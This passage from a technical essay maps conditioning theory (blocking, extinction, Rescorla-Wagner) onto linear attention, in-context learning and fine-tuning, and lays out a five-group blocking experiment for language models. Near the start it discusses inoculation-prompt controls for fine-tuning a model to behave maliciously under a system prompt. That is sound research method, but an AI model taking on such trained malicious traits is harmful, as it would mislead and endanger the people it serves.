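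The third comparison is easy to neglect. An instruction to be malicious may make even an untrained model behave badly, so a model that behaves badly under that instruction after fine-tuning may not have learned to do so. To control for the change of prompt, Riché and Warncke recommend three unrelated system prompts: one for training the baseline, one for the intervention and one for testing both.

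The last comparison borrows from the renewal experiments in which researchers extinguished the first box. Training the prompt without the trait should remove any strength the prompt has of its own, but if the prompt acts as a gate for the original requests, its control over them may survive. A transfer test would add evidence. *US specificity of occasion setting* explains that if an occasion setter controls the link between a cue and its outcome, it should also affect a new cue, especially one with the same outcome. If the animal has instead learned the original combination as a single stimulus, there is usually no reason for a shared outcome to matter. For a language model, the researcher would teach the same trait with a new kind of request, under a different condition, and then test whether the first prompt also controls the trait on the new requests.

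## Cue competition within the context window

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a language model can also learn associations from its prompt without changing them, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt pairs invented words with translations, the model can often use those pairs later in the same text. These associations last only while the prompt stays in the context window, the text the model can read at once. Cues in a prompt might compete as cues in training do, but through a different mechanism.

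*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes networks whose weights change at two speeds. The slow weights change during training and then stay fixed, while the fast weights start at zero with each new text and change with every token. The slow weights determine what the network writes into the fast ones, so training shapes how the network learns from a prompt.

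### Attention as a memory

In an attention layer, the slow weights turn each token into three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query. The layer stores each value under its key and uses the query to look up stored values. Standard (softmax) attention keeps every key and value separately. It compares the query with every key and returns an average of the values, weighted towards those whose keys match it most closely. The store grows with the text, so processing long texts takes a lot of memory and computation.

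Linear attention replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size, S. For a token with key k and value v, the simplest version makes the update

S ← S + kᵀv,

where kᵀv is a table containing every product of a number in k and a number in v. Looking up a query q returns qS. Irie and Gershman point out a drawback: if the same pair occurs twice, the memory returns twice the correct value.

DeltaNet, a variant from 2021, avoids this by first checking what the memory already returns for the key:

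S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS).

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) identifies kS as the current prediction, v as the target and β as the learning rate. The update is again the Widrow-Hoff rule, but the network applies it as it processes the input and computes a new β for each token.

### Blocking in the equations

Qiao matches DeltaNet, a version of linear attention, to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The key k represents the cues present on a trial, the value is the outcome, and S holds the associative strengths. If a key contains both A and X, kS adds their predictions, so the same error updates the associative strengths of both cues. The proof only substitutes one set of symbols for the other. Testing X also matches a conditioning test if the query represents X as the key did during learning, but the two representations may differ in a trained network.

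Qiao measures blocking with an index,

1 − (response to X after blocking) / (response to X in the control),

where the control replaces the earlier A+ trials with trials of an unrelated cue. An index of 0 means no blocking, and 1 means that X produces no response at all. Suppose that A and X are separate, equally strong parts of the key. After p pairings of A with the outcome at learning rate α, the remaining error is (1 − α)^p. The compound trials then remove the same fraction of the error in both conditions, so X's strength after blocking is (1 − α)^p times its strength in the control. The index is therefore

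1 − (1 − α)^p,

however many compound trials follow. With α = 0.3 and eight A+ trials, it is 0.942. Simple linear attention gives exactly 0, because it adds the same amount to X's entry on every compound trial, whatever it has stored for A.

The formula depends on how the network represents the compound. If A and X are orthogonal and each have length 1, their sum has length √2. Rescaling the sum to length 1 divides each cue's contribution by √2, so A predicts only 0.942/√2, or 0.67, of the outcome when the compound appears. X can learn from the remaining 0.33, and the index falls to about 0.67. Qiao's simulation with random cue vectors gave 0.672. With this rescaling, even unlimited training on A could not raise the index above 0.71.

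In ordinary text, two cues often arrive as separate tokens. If their keys don't overlap, each token produces its own error, and what the memory has learned about A doesn't affect what it learns about X. Blocking therefore also requires an earlier part of the network to combine the cues into one key, or at least give them overlapping keys.

Blocking also doesn't follow from the popular idea that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues in which simple linear attention reproduces one step of gradient descent on all the examples in a prompt. The step computes every error from the same starting weights, so A+ examples early in the prompt don't reduce the error on later AX+ examples. Blocking occurs only if the prediction changes between examples, as it does in DeltaNet.

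### What survives training

Qiao's simulations matched the blocking formula to within 0.0000001 at five learning rates, but this only confirms the algebra. In a trained network, the slow weights determine the keys, values and learning rates, and might do so in a way that prevents blocking. Qiao therefore trained small networks on prompts containing 4 to 16 random pairs of cues and outcomes, then tested them on conditioning sequences that were not in the training data.

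The first test measured how closely the direction of a network's output matched that of the correct outcome. In one-layer networks, the blocking index was 0.084 for the delta rule and 0.002 for simple linear attention, which Qiao calls Hebbian. The two had learned the basic task about equally well, with accuracies of 0.82 and 0.85. The 0.084 can't be compared directly with the 0.942 from the equations, because this test ignores the size of the output and scores a weak response in the right direction as highly as a strong one.

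The second test presented the target cue with another cue that predicted a different outcome. If the target had been blocked, the response should be close to the other cue's outcome rather than a mixture of the two outcomes.

| Type of attention | Closest learning theory | Index from the equations | Blocking effect in trained networks, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear | Association by pairing alone | 0 | 0.017 |
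| Linear with decay | The same, with fading memory | 0 | 0.040 |
| Delta rule | Rescorla-Wagner | 0.942 | 0.103 |
| Delta rule with associability | Pearce-Hall | 0.999 | 0.123 |
| Softmax | No exact match | 0 | 0.014 |

Rules with an error term ranked above those without one in both tests, but the tests don't establish how strong the blocking was. Adding a second layer made the first test less reliable, because one of three training runs produced most of the delta rule's average effect.

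Qiao's results on overshadowing are less informative because they lack a control trained on X alone. After training on a compound in which one cue was three times as intense as the other, every rule except softmax responded about three times as strongly to the more intense cue. But under simple linear attention, X's entry would be the same with or without A, so there is no overshadowing.

### Extinction without recovery

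In animals, an extinguished response often returns in part after a delay, with no further training. This spontaneous recovery suggests that extinction leaves some of the original association in place. In a delta-rule memory, by contrast, presenting A without the outcome drives A's entry towards zero, and later tokens with unrelated keys don't change that entry. Qiao proves that the response can't recover under these conditions. In simulations, one new pairing after extinction produced a response only 1.06 times as large as one pairing would have produced for a new cue, so almost nothing of the old association remained.

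The proof covers a single memory, so Qiao also looked for recovery in trained networks. Two-layer DeltaNets at first seemed to recover 8% of the lost response. But the networks tended to produce the only outcome in the prompt even for cues they had never seen, and some tests came later in the sequence than any position used in training. After Qiao controlled for both problems, the largest average rise in any of 20 settings, covering 60 networks, was 0.29%. The results for simple linear attention don't show whether it would recover, because it never extinguished the response.

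This doesn't mean that a trait removed by fine-tuning will stay away, because fine-tuning changes the slow weights.

### A learning rate that depends on surprise

Qiao also used Pearce and Hall's theory to design a new kind of attention. It keeps a second memory of how surprising the outcomes were when each feature of the key was last active, and adjusts the delta rule's learning rate accordingly:

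β = β₀ × 2σ(wα + b).

Here β₀ is the ordinary learning rate, α is the recent surprise associated with the current key, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b. If both are 0, the rule is the same as DeltaNet's. A positive w makes the network learn faster about cues with surprising histories.

With w set by hand to 0.75, the network learned 1.75 times as fast about a cue whose outcome kept changing as about one whose outcome stayed the same. Qiao then built a task in which this difference should help. Half the cues had a new outcome each time, and the network had to output the latest one, so the best learning rate for them is high. The other cues had one true outcome, presented several times with random noise, so the best learning rate for them is low.

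The new rule scored 0.755 and DeltaNet 0.759. Across ten training runs, the 95% confidence interval excluded an advantage for the new rule of more than a quarter of a percentage point. However, w stayed close to 0 during training, averaging 0.022, so the networks hardly used the mechanism. This training did not strongly favor using it, so the result doesn't rule out that associability can help.

### From small networks to language models

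Softmax attention scored highest on this task, at 0.805, and most of what researchers know about language models comes from models that use it. Softmax attention has no exact counterpart among the learning theories. Stored items compete for weight when the layer looks something up, but the layer stores each value without subtracting a prediction. Even this description predicts the behavior of trained networks poorly. The softmax equation implies that equal numbers of trials with and without the outcome should halve the response, but in trained softmax networks the response fell by 99%.

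Qiao's networks also had at most two layers and learned only artificial tasks. But delta-rule layers occur in much larger models too. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a 125-billion-parameter language model with three such layers for every layer of full attention. These delta-rule layers let old memories decay slightly before computing the error and rescale every key to length 1, so the lower blocking figure is probably the more relevant one. Some efficient alternatives to softmax attention don't correct errors. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) notes that Mamba-3, for example, doesn't subtract what its memory already returns.

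In such hybrid models, competition might affect some kinds of behavior more than others. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two models read a context, then erased either the softmax store or the fixed-size memory before asking a question. With only the softmax store, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items, but almost never followed an instruction to answer in a particular language. With only the fixed-size memory, they couldn't look up items at all, but kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy at using the requested language.

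Blocking in a prompt might therefore affect a model's language or persona more than its recall of facts, but the experiment doesn't test this. One of the two models, Falcon-H1, showed the same division even though its Mamba layers have no error term, so the division is not evidence of error correction. Comparing how instructions compete in the two models would be a more direct test, though the models also differ in other ways.

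### Fitting the rule to a model's answers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescorla-Wagner Steering of LLMs for Undesired Behaviors over Disproportionate Inappropriate Context*, the published version of *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, gave language models questions along with 20 passages, some of which contained false or otherwise inappropriate material. In their looser version of the rule, V_i is the probability that a model bases its answer on passages of type i, and another passage of that type changes it by

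ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − V_i − γ Σ V_j),

where the sum covers the other types. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner rule. But these probabilities add up to 1, and λ is also 1, so the expression in brackets equals

(1 − γ)(1 − V_i).

If γ is 1, the error is always zero and nothing changes, so the fitted model needs a different γ. (The paper divides by 1 − γ instead of multiplying, but the fitted coefficient accounts for the difference.) The remaining expression depends only on V_i, so the fitted equation lacks the shared error that explains blocking. When one type of passage gains probability, another still loses it, but only because the researchers rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

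The equation predicts that the first bad passage does the most harm and each later one does less. The results broadly fit this prediction. The quality score of Qwen2, a small model, fell from 74.1 with no bad passages to 61.9 with one, then more slowly to 47.8 with 19. Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficients from some of a model's answers and used them to predict its answers to other prompts. An equation that fits well can therefore summarize how sensitive a model is to bad passages and help predict its response to new mixtures.

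It can't show that the model learns from prediction errors. If each bad passage independently had a probability c of spoiling the answer, the chance that at least one of n passages did so would be

1 − (1 − c)^n,

which has the same shape without any learning. The researchers also rotated the passages through every position to average out the effects of order, whereas blocking depends on what comes first. They acknowledge that answering from a prompt is a "static, one-shot inference", unlike an animal's learning over many trials, and that the analogy is approximate.

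Fine-tuning models to judge each passage before answering kept Qwen2's score between 74 and 78 at every proportion of bad passages. The result is useful, but it would fit any theory in which a little bad material does a lot of harm.

A learning rule is easier to test when the model receives outcomes one at a time. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) used such tasks, adapted from psychology, and found that language models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones. The pattern reversed when the models were told what an unchosen option would have produced, and it disappeared when the task didn't imply that they were in control. Control also mattered for Kang and colleagues' rats, which showed blocking only if they started the trials themselves. A learning rate estimated from one prompt may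 therefore not apply to another that describes the same outcomes differently.

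## How to run a blocking experiment on a fine-tuned model

No published study appears to have run the full blocking design on a language model's weights, with two input features that predict the same label. The closest experiments lack a stage or a control. Some inoculation studies trained the first cue beforehand, but that cue was an instruction or an adapter instead of a feature of the text. The project *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* fine-tuned a language model on 663 pairs of text features, but always on both features at once. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reports blocking after 100 trials with the first cue alone, but in a small recurrent network modeled on the cortex.

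### Five groups

Suppose a model reads short texts and answers P or Q. Cue A is the format, with a bulleted list for P and a numbered list for Q. Cue X is the subject, with medicine for P and law for Q. A text can also be an ordinary paragraph or cover an everyday topic such as gardening, so A and X can each appear without the other. This wouldn't be possible if one of the cues were whether the text is in Spanish or English. Cue B is the opening line, with a date for P and a place name for Q.

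| Group | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 2,000 A+ | 2,000 AX+ |
| Blocking control | 2,000 B+ | 2,000 AX+ |
| Compound only | None | 2,000 AX+ |
| X only | None | 2,000 X+ |
| Untrained | None | None |

The researcher then tests every group on X alone. The difference between the blocking group and its control measures blocking, and the difference between the compound-only and X-only groups measures overshadowing. Comparing the blocking control with the compound-only group shows what practice at the task does by itself. For example, the B+ stage teaches the model to answer with a single letter and may make all its answers more confident. Testing the untrained model shows how it answers medical and legal texts before fine-tuning.

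It is better to use two control procedures for blocking than one. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) lists reliance on a single control procedure as one possible reason for the failures that Maes and colleagues reported.

Studies of shortcuts usually compare models trained on data with and without the shortcut. If the shortcut is missing from the second dataset, this resembles comparing the compound-only and X-only groups. But researchers often test on conflicting items, such as a numbered list about medicine, and a model can fail on these just because A is strong. If the shortcut is present in the second dataset but unrelated to the label, the control model also learns to disregard A, which makes the design closer to a relative validity experiment.

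Neither version trains A first, so neither measures blocking. Pretraining may still have made one feature easier to learn. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, an image network learned to tell dogs from cats in photographs where color also indicated the species. Trained from scratch, the network relied on color, but a pretrained version relied more on the animals themselves. The usual comparison could therefore include an unknown amount of blocking from pretraining.

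Psychologists often run the blocking and control conditions in the same person. *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes* (Thorwart and Livesey, 2016) describes the standard version, in which people learn A+ and then both AX+ and CD+. X, C and D precede the outcome equally often, so a lower rating for X than for C and D indicates blocking. Thorwart and Livesey also discuss an experiment without C and D, in which Waldmann and Holyoak showed two groups the same pairings but described the cues as causes to one group and as symptoms of a disease to the other. People rated X higher when it was described as a symptom, but without control cues this could mean either weaker blocking or higher ratings in general.

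In a network, this version gives both conditions the same number of updates and the same random seed. However, learning about C and D can change the network's response to X through shared weights, so separate models are safer.

### Keeping the groups comparable

The number of updates should be fixed in advance, because stopping each run when it performs well can give the groups very different amounts of training. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) trained small networks on images that could be classified by either the scatter of the pixels or a combination of plus signs and crosses. Networks trained on both cues scored 96% on the scatter alone but only 33%, which is chance level, on the symbols alone. Networks trained only on the symbols scored 100% on them.

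This looks like complete overshadowing, but training lasted about 46 passes through the data with both cues and 849 with the symbols alone. Training length is probably not the full explanation, because networks trained for about 70 passes scored 85% on the symbols when the scatter was misleading in 23% of the images. Testing the symbols-only networks after 46 passes would have given a fairer comparison.

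The researcher should also reset the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule at the start of stage two in every group. Otherwise, the blocking group and its control might learn about X at a different rate from the groups that skipped stage one.

Counterbalancing means swapping the features' roles, so that format is A in half the runs and subject is A in the other half. The way the features' values are paired can also affect which feature the model learns. The feature-strength project trained a model to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones, and the model learned to sort by mood. When the project paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, the model sorted by confidence instead. Swapping the roles, the pairing, and the letters P and Q gives eight versions of the experiment.

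Single-cue test items should be texts that the model can process normally, such as an ordinary paragraph about medicine. A list with its bullets deleted might not qualify. The blocking group and its control both move from lists in training to paragraphs in the test, so generalization decrement should affect them about equally. The X-only group has trained on paragraphs, which gives it an advantage in the overshadowing comparison. A second test could put the medical and legal texts in tables, a format new to every group.

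Each training run counts as one animal in the statistics, however many texts the researcher tests it on. In the feature-strength project, about 40% of runs with two similarly strong features ended with the model giving the same answer to almost everything. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model relied on.

Before looking at the results for X, the researcher needs a rule for handling runs that failed to learn the training pairings. *Evidence of absence*, which used a blocking task about food poisoning, excluded nine people who had not learned the pairings or had not used the response keys properly. The equivalent for a fine-tuned model would be to exclude runs that fail on A after stage one or on AX after stage two, and to report how many were excluded. Excluding runs because of their response to X would bias the result.

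Tests at several checkpoints show whether an effect fades. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained image networks on photographs overlaid with textures. The first stage of training varied how often the texture matched the object's class, and in the second stage the texture was a reliable cue. The table shows how often the networks identified the object when the texture indicated another class.

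| Textures in stage one | Before stage two | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the class | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Matched the class in 75% of images | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Testing only at the end would have suggested that the first stage made no difference. The result also doesn't rule out that learning about objects can block learning about textures. Even the better networks recognized objects poorly after the first stage, so they still made large errors from which they could learn about textures. The first stage also wasn't a true A+ stage, because both cues were present.

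### Measuring the block

Qiao's blocking index also works for fine-tuning:

index = 1 − R_blocked / R_control.

R is the average log-odds of the correct answer on X alone, minus the same average for the untrained model. Each average weights P and Q texts equally, which cancels any constant preference for one letter.

The following figures are invented, on the assumption that the log-odds vary between texts with a standard deviation of 1. The last column adds another cue, G, which favors the wrong answer.

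| Group | Log-odds, X alone | Accuracy, X alone | Accuracy, X against G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 2.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| Blocking control | 4.0 | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| Compound only | 4.2 | 100.0% | 88.5% |
| X only | 6.0 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Untrained | 0.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The blocking index is 1 − 2.0/4.0, or 0.50, when calculated from log-odds, but 1 − 47.7/50.0, or 0.05, when calculated from accuracy above chance. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the same model shows substantial blocking or almost none. The overshadowing index is 0.30 from log-odds and 0 from accuracy. If the log-odds vary equally in both groups, accuracy always gives a smaller index because it can't rise above 100%.

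Log-odds can mislead too. In the earlier cross-entropy example, the index falls over time while the difference between the two weights grows, so the researcher should report both. Measures that ignore the strength of the response are worse. Qiao's measure based only on the direction of a network's output was almost zero for every type of attention when the cues were dense random patterns.

The last column of the table shows a summation test, which keeps accuracy away from its ceiling. Before stage one, every trained group learns cue G, a closing phrase that has one wording for P and another for Q. At test, X and G indicate different answers. If G contributes −3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, the total is −1 for the blocking group and +1 for its control, and the difference in accuracy grows from 2 points to 68.

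A would not work in place of G, because stage one makes A stronger in the blocking group than in the control. G gets the same training in every group, although the researcher should check that its strength is still equal across groups at the end. The test assumes that the effects of X and G sum. It provides little extra information when the researcher can read the log-odds of P and Q directly. It is more useful for a trait such as flattery, which a judge may only be able to mark as present or absent.

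### Separating the explanations

If the blocking group responds less to X, the cause could be a lack of shared error, a change in attention (such as a weakened path from X to the output), a failure to express what the model learned, or conditionalization. Tan and colleagues suggest that reduced error and conditionalization may both contribute to inoculation prompting.

Further training stages can help to distinguish these explanations. One such stage could change the outcome, as Kamin did by strengthening the shock. Halfway through stage two, the target could gain a second letter, Y or Z, which both A and X predict. The model hasn't learned to predict this letter, so the error is large again. If learning about X was held back only by a lack of error, the model should now learn to predict the new letter from X as fast as the control does. Slower learning would suggest a change in attention.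 Attention theories predict normal learning about a new cue, so the new letter has to be added after X has been redundant for a while.

Extinguishing A is harder in a classifier than in a rat because there is no equivalent of leaving out the shock. The researcher can assign the labels P and Q to the lists at random until A no longer affects the answer. The control group needs the same stage because training on A may change the response to X through shared weights.

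To test for backward blocking, the researcher can reverse the stages and train AX+ before A+. The researcher can also train X first and test whether it blocks A, since the two features may not behave alike. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, where the features had separate targets, a hard feature trained first dominated the hidden layer only until the network began learning the easy one.

The strength of A can vary with the number of A+ examples, say 0, 50, 200 and 2,000. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, after long AX+ training,

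index = V_A / λ,

where V_A is A's strength at the start of stage two. A plot of the index against A's measured strength should therefore be a straight line. Changing the text itself is another option. When the feature-strength project made the losing feature more intense, for instance by making every sentence a lie, the log-odds moved towards it by 3.7 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 40. This reversed the winner in 58% of near-ties but not where one feature was clearly stronger.

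Two further tests are useful. One measures the effect of X while A stays the same:

E = ½ [z(bulleted, medicine) − z(bulleted, law)],

where z is the log-odds of P. The researcher compares E with the same quantity for ordinary paragraphs. If the cues simply add, the two are equal, whereas under conditionalization X has a larger effect in lists. The other test trains the model on X alone afterwards and compares its progress with that on a new cue.

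| Test | Shared error | Changed attention | Failed expression | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone, compared with the blocking control | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Similar, weak in both |
| Learning a new outcome from X late in stage two | Normal | Slow | Normal | Normal, but visible mainly with A |
| X alone after extinction of A | No change | No change | Recovers | No change |
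| A+ after AX+ | No blocking | No blocking | Blocking | No blocking |
| More training on A | Blocking grows steadily | Blocking once A is the better predictor | Blocking grows steadily | Little effect |
| Effect of X when A is present | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Later X+ training, compared with a new cue | Similar speed | Slower | Faster | Faster |

The table's predictions are for pure cases, and a real model could combine several of these cases. The main complication is shared weights, which could cause a change in X where the table predicts none.

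### Making predictions in advance

Simulators can generate predictions from such a design before any training begins. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) describes a free program that simulates five theories of conditioning: the Rescorla-Wagner rule, later versions of Mackintosh's theory and the Pearce-Hall model, and two models that combine ideas about attention. The user enters the design in a table with a row for each group and a column for each phase, writing 12A+ for twelve A+ trials, for example. The user can also set the salience of each cue, change β and λ between phases, and treat a compound as an additional cue.

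One of their examples follows a rat experiment with 12 A+ trials, then four AX+ and four CD+ trials, and finally tests of X and its control, D. With λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and every salience at 0.15, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the following associative strengths before the test. The second row doubles the salience of X and D.

| Salience of X and D | X | D | Difference | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
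| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.191 | 0.116 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.134 | 0.341 | 0.207 | 0.61 |

Doubling the salience strengthens X but leaves the index unchanged. In the extended Mackintosh theory, higher salience strengthens D considerably but X hardly at all, so blocking increases relative to the control. A researcher could test these predictions on a language model by making the medical and legal content more prominent in both groups.

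Fixman and colleagues' simulation of learned irrelevance also gives predictions for the earlier proposal to add a meaningless tag during pretraining. They compared later learning about a cue that had been paired with the outcome at random, a cue that had been presented without the outcome, and a new cue. The revised Pearce-Hall model predicts the slowest learning for the cue presented without the outcome. The extended Mackintosh theory predicts slow learning only for the randomly paired cue. Both combined models predict the slowest learning for the randomly paired cue and the fastest for the new cue, which matches the animal results.

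PALMS is better at predicting the order of the groups than the exact size of an effect in a network, because it updates strengths after single trials, gives every cue its own strength, and doesn't use cross-entropy. A small simulation with the network's actual loss and batch size would be a useful addition. The program's symbol for a double-strength outcome doubles β, not λ, so simulating Kamin's unblocking result requires raising λ for the second phase instead.

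To avoid circular reasoning, the researcher should estimate the salience of A and X from separate training runs on each, before seeing any results from the compound groups.
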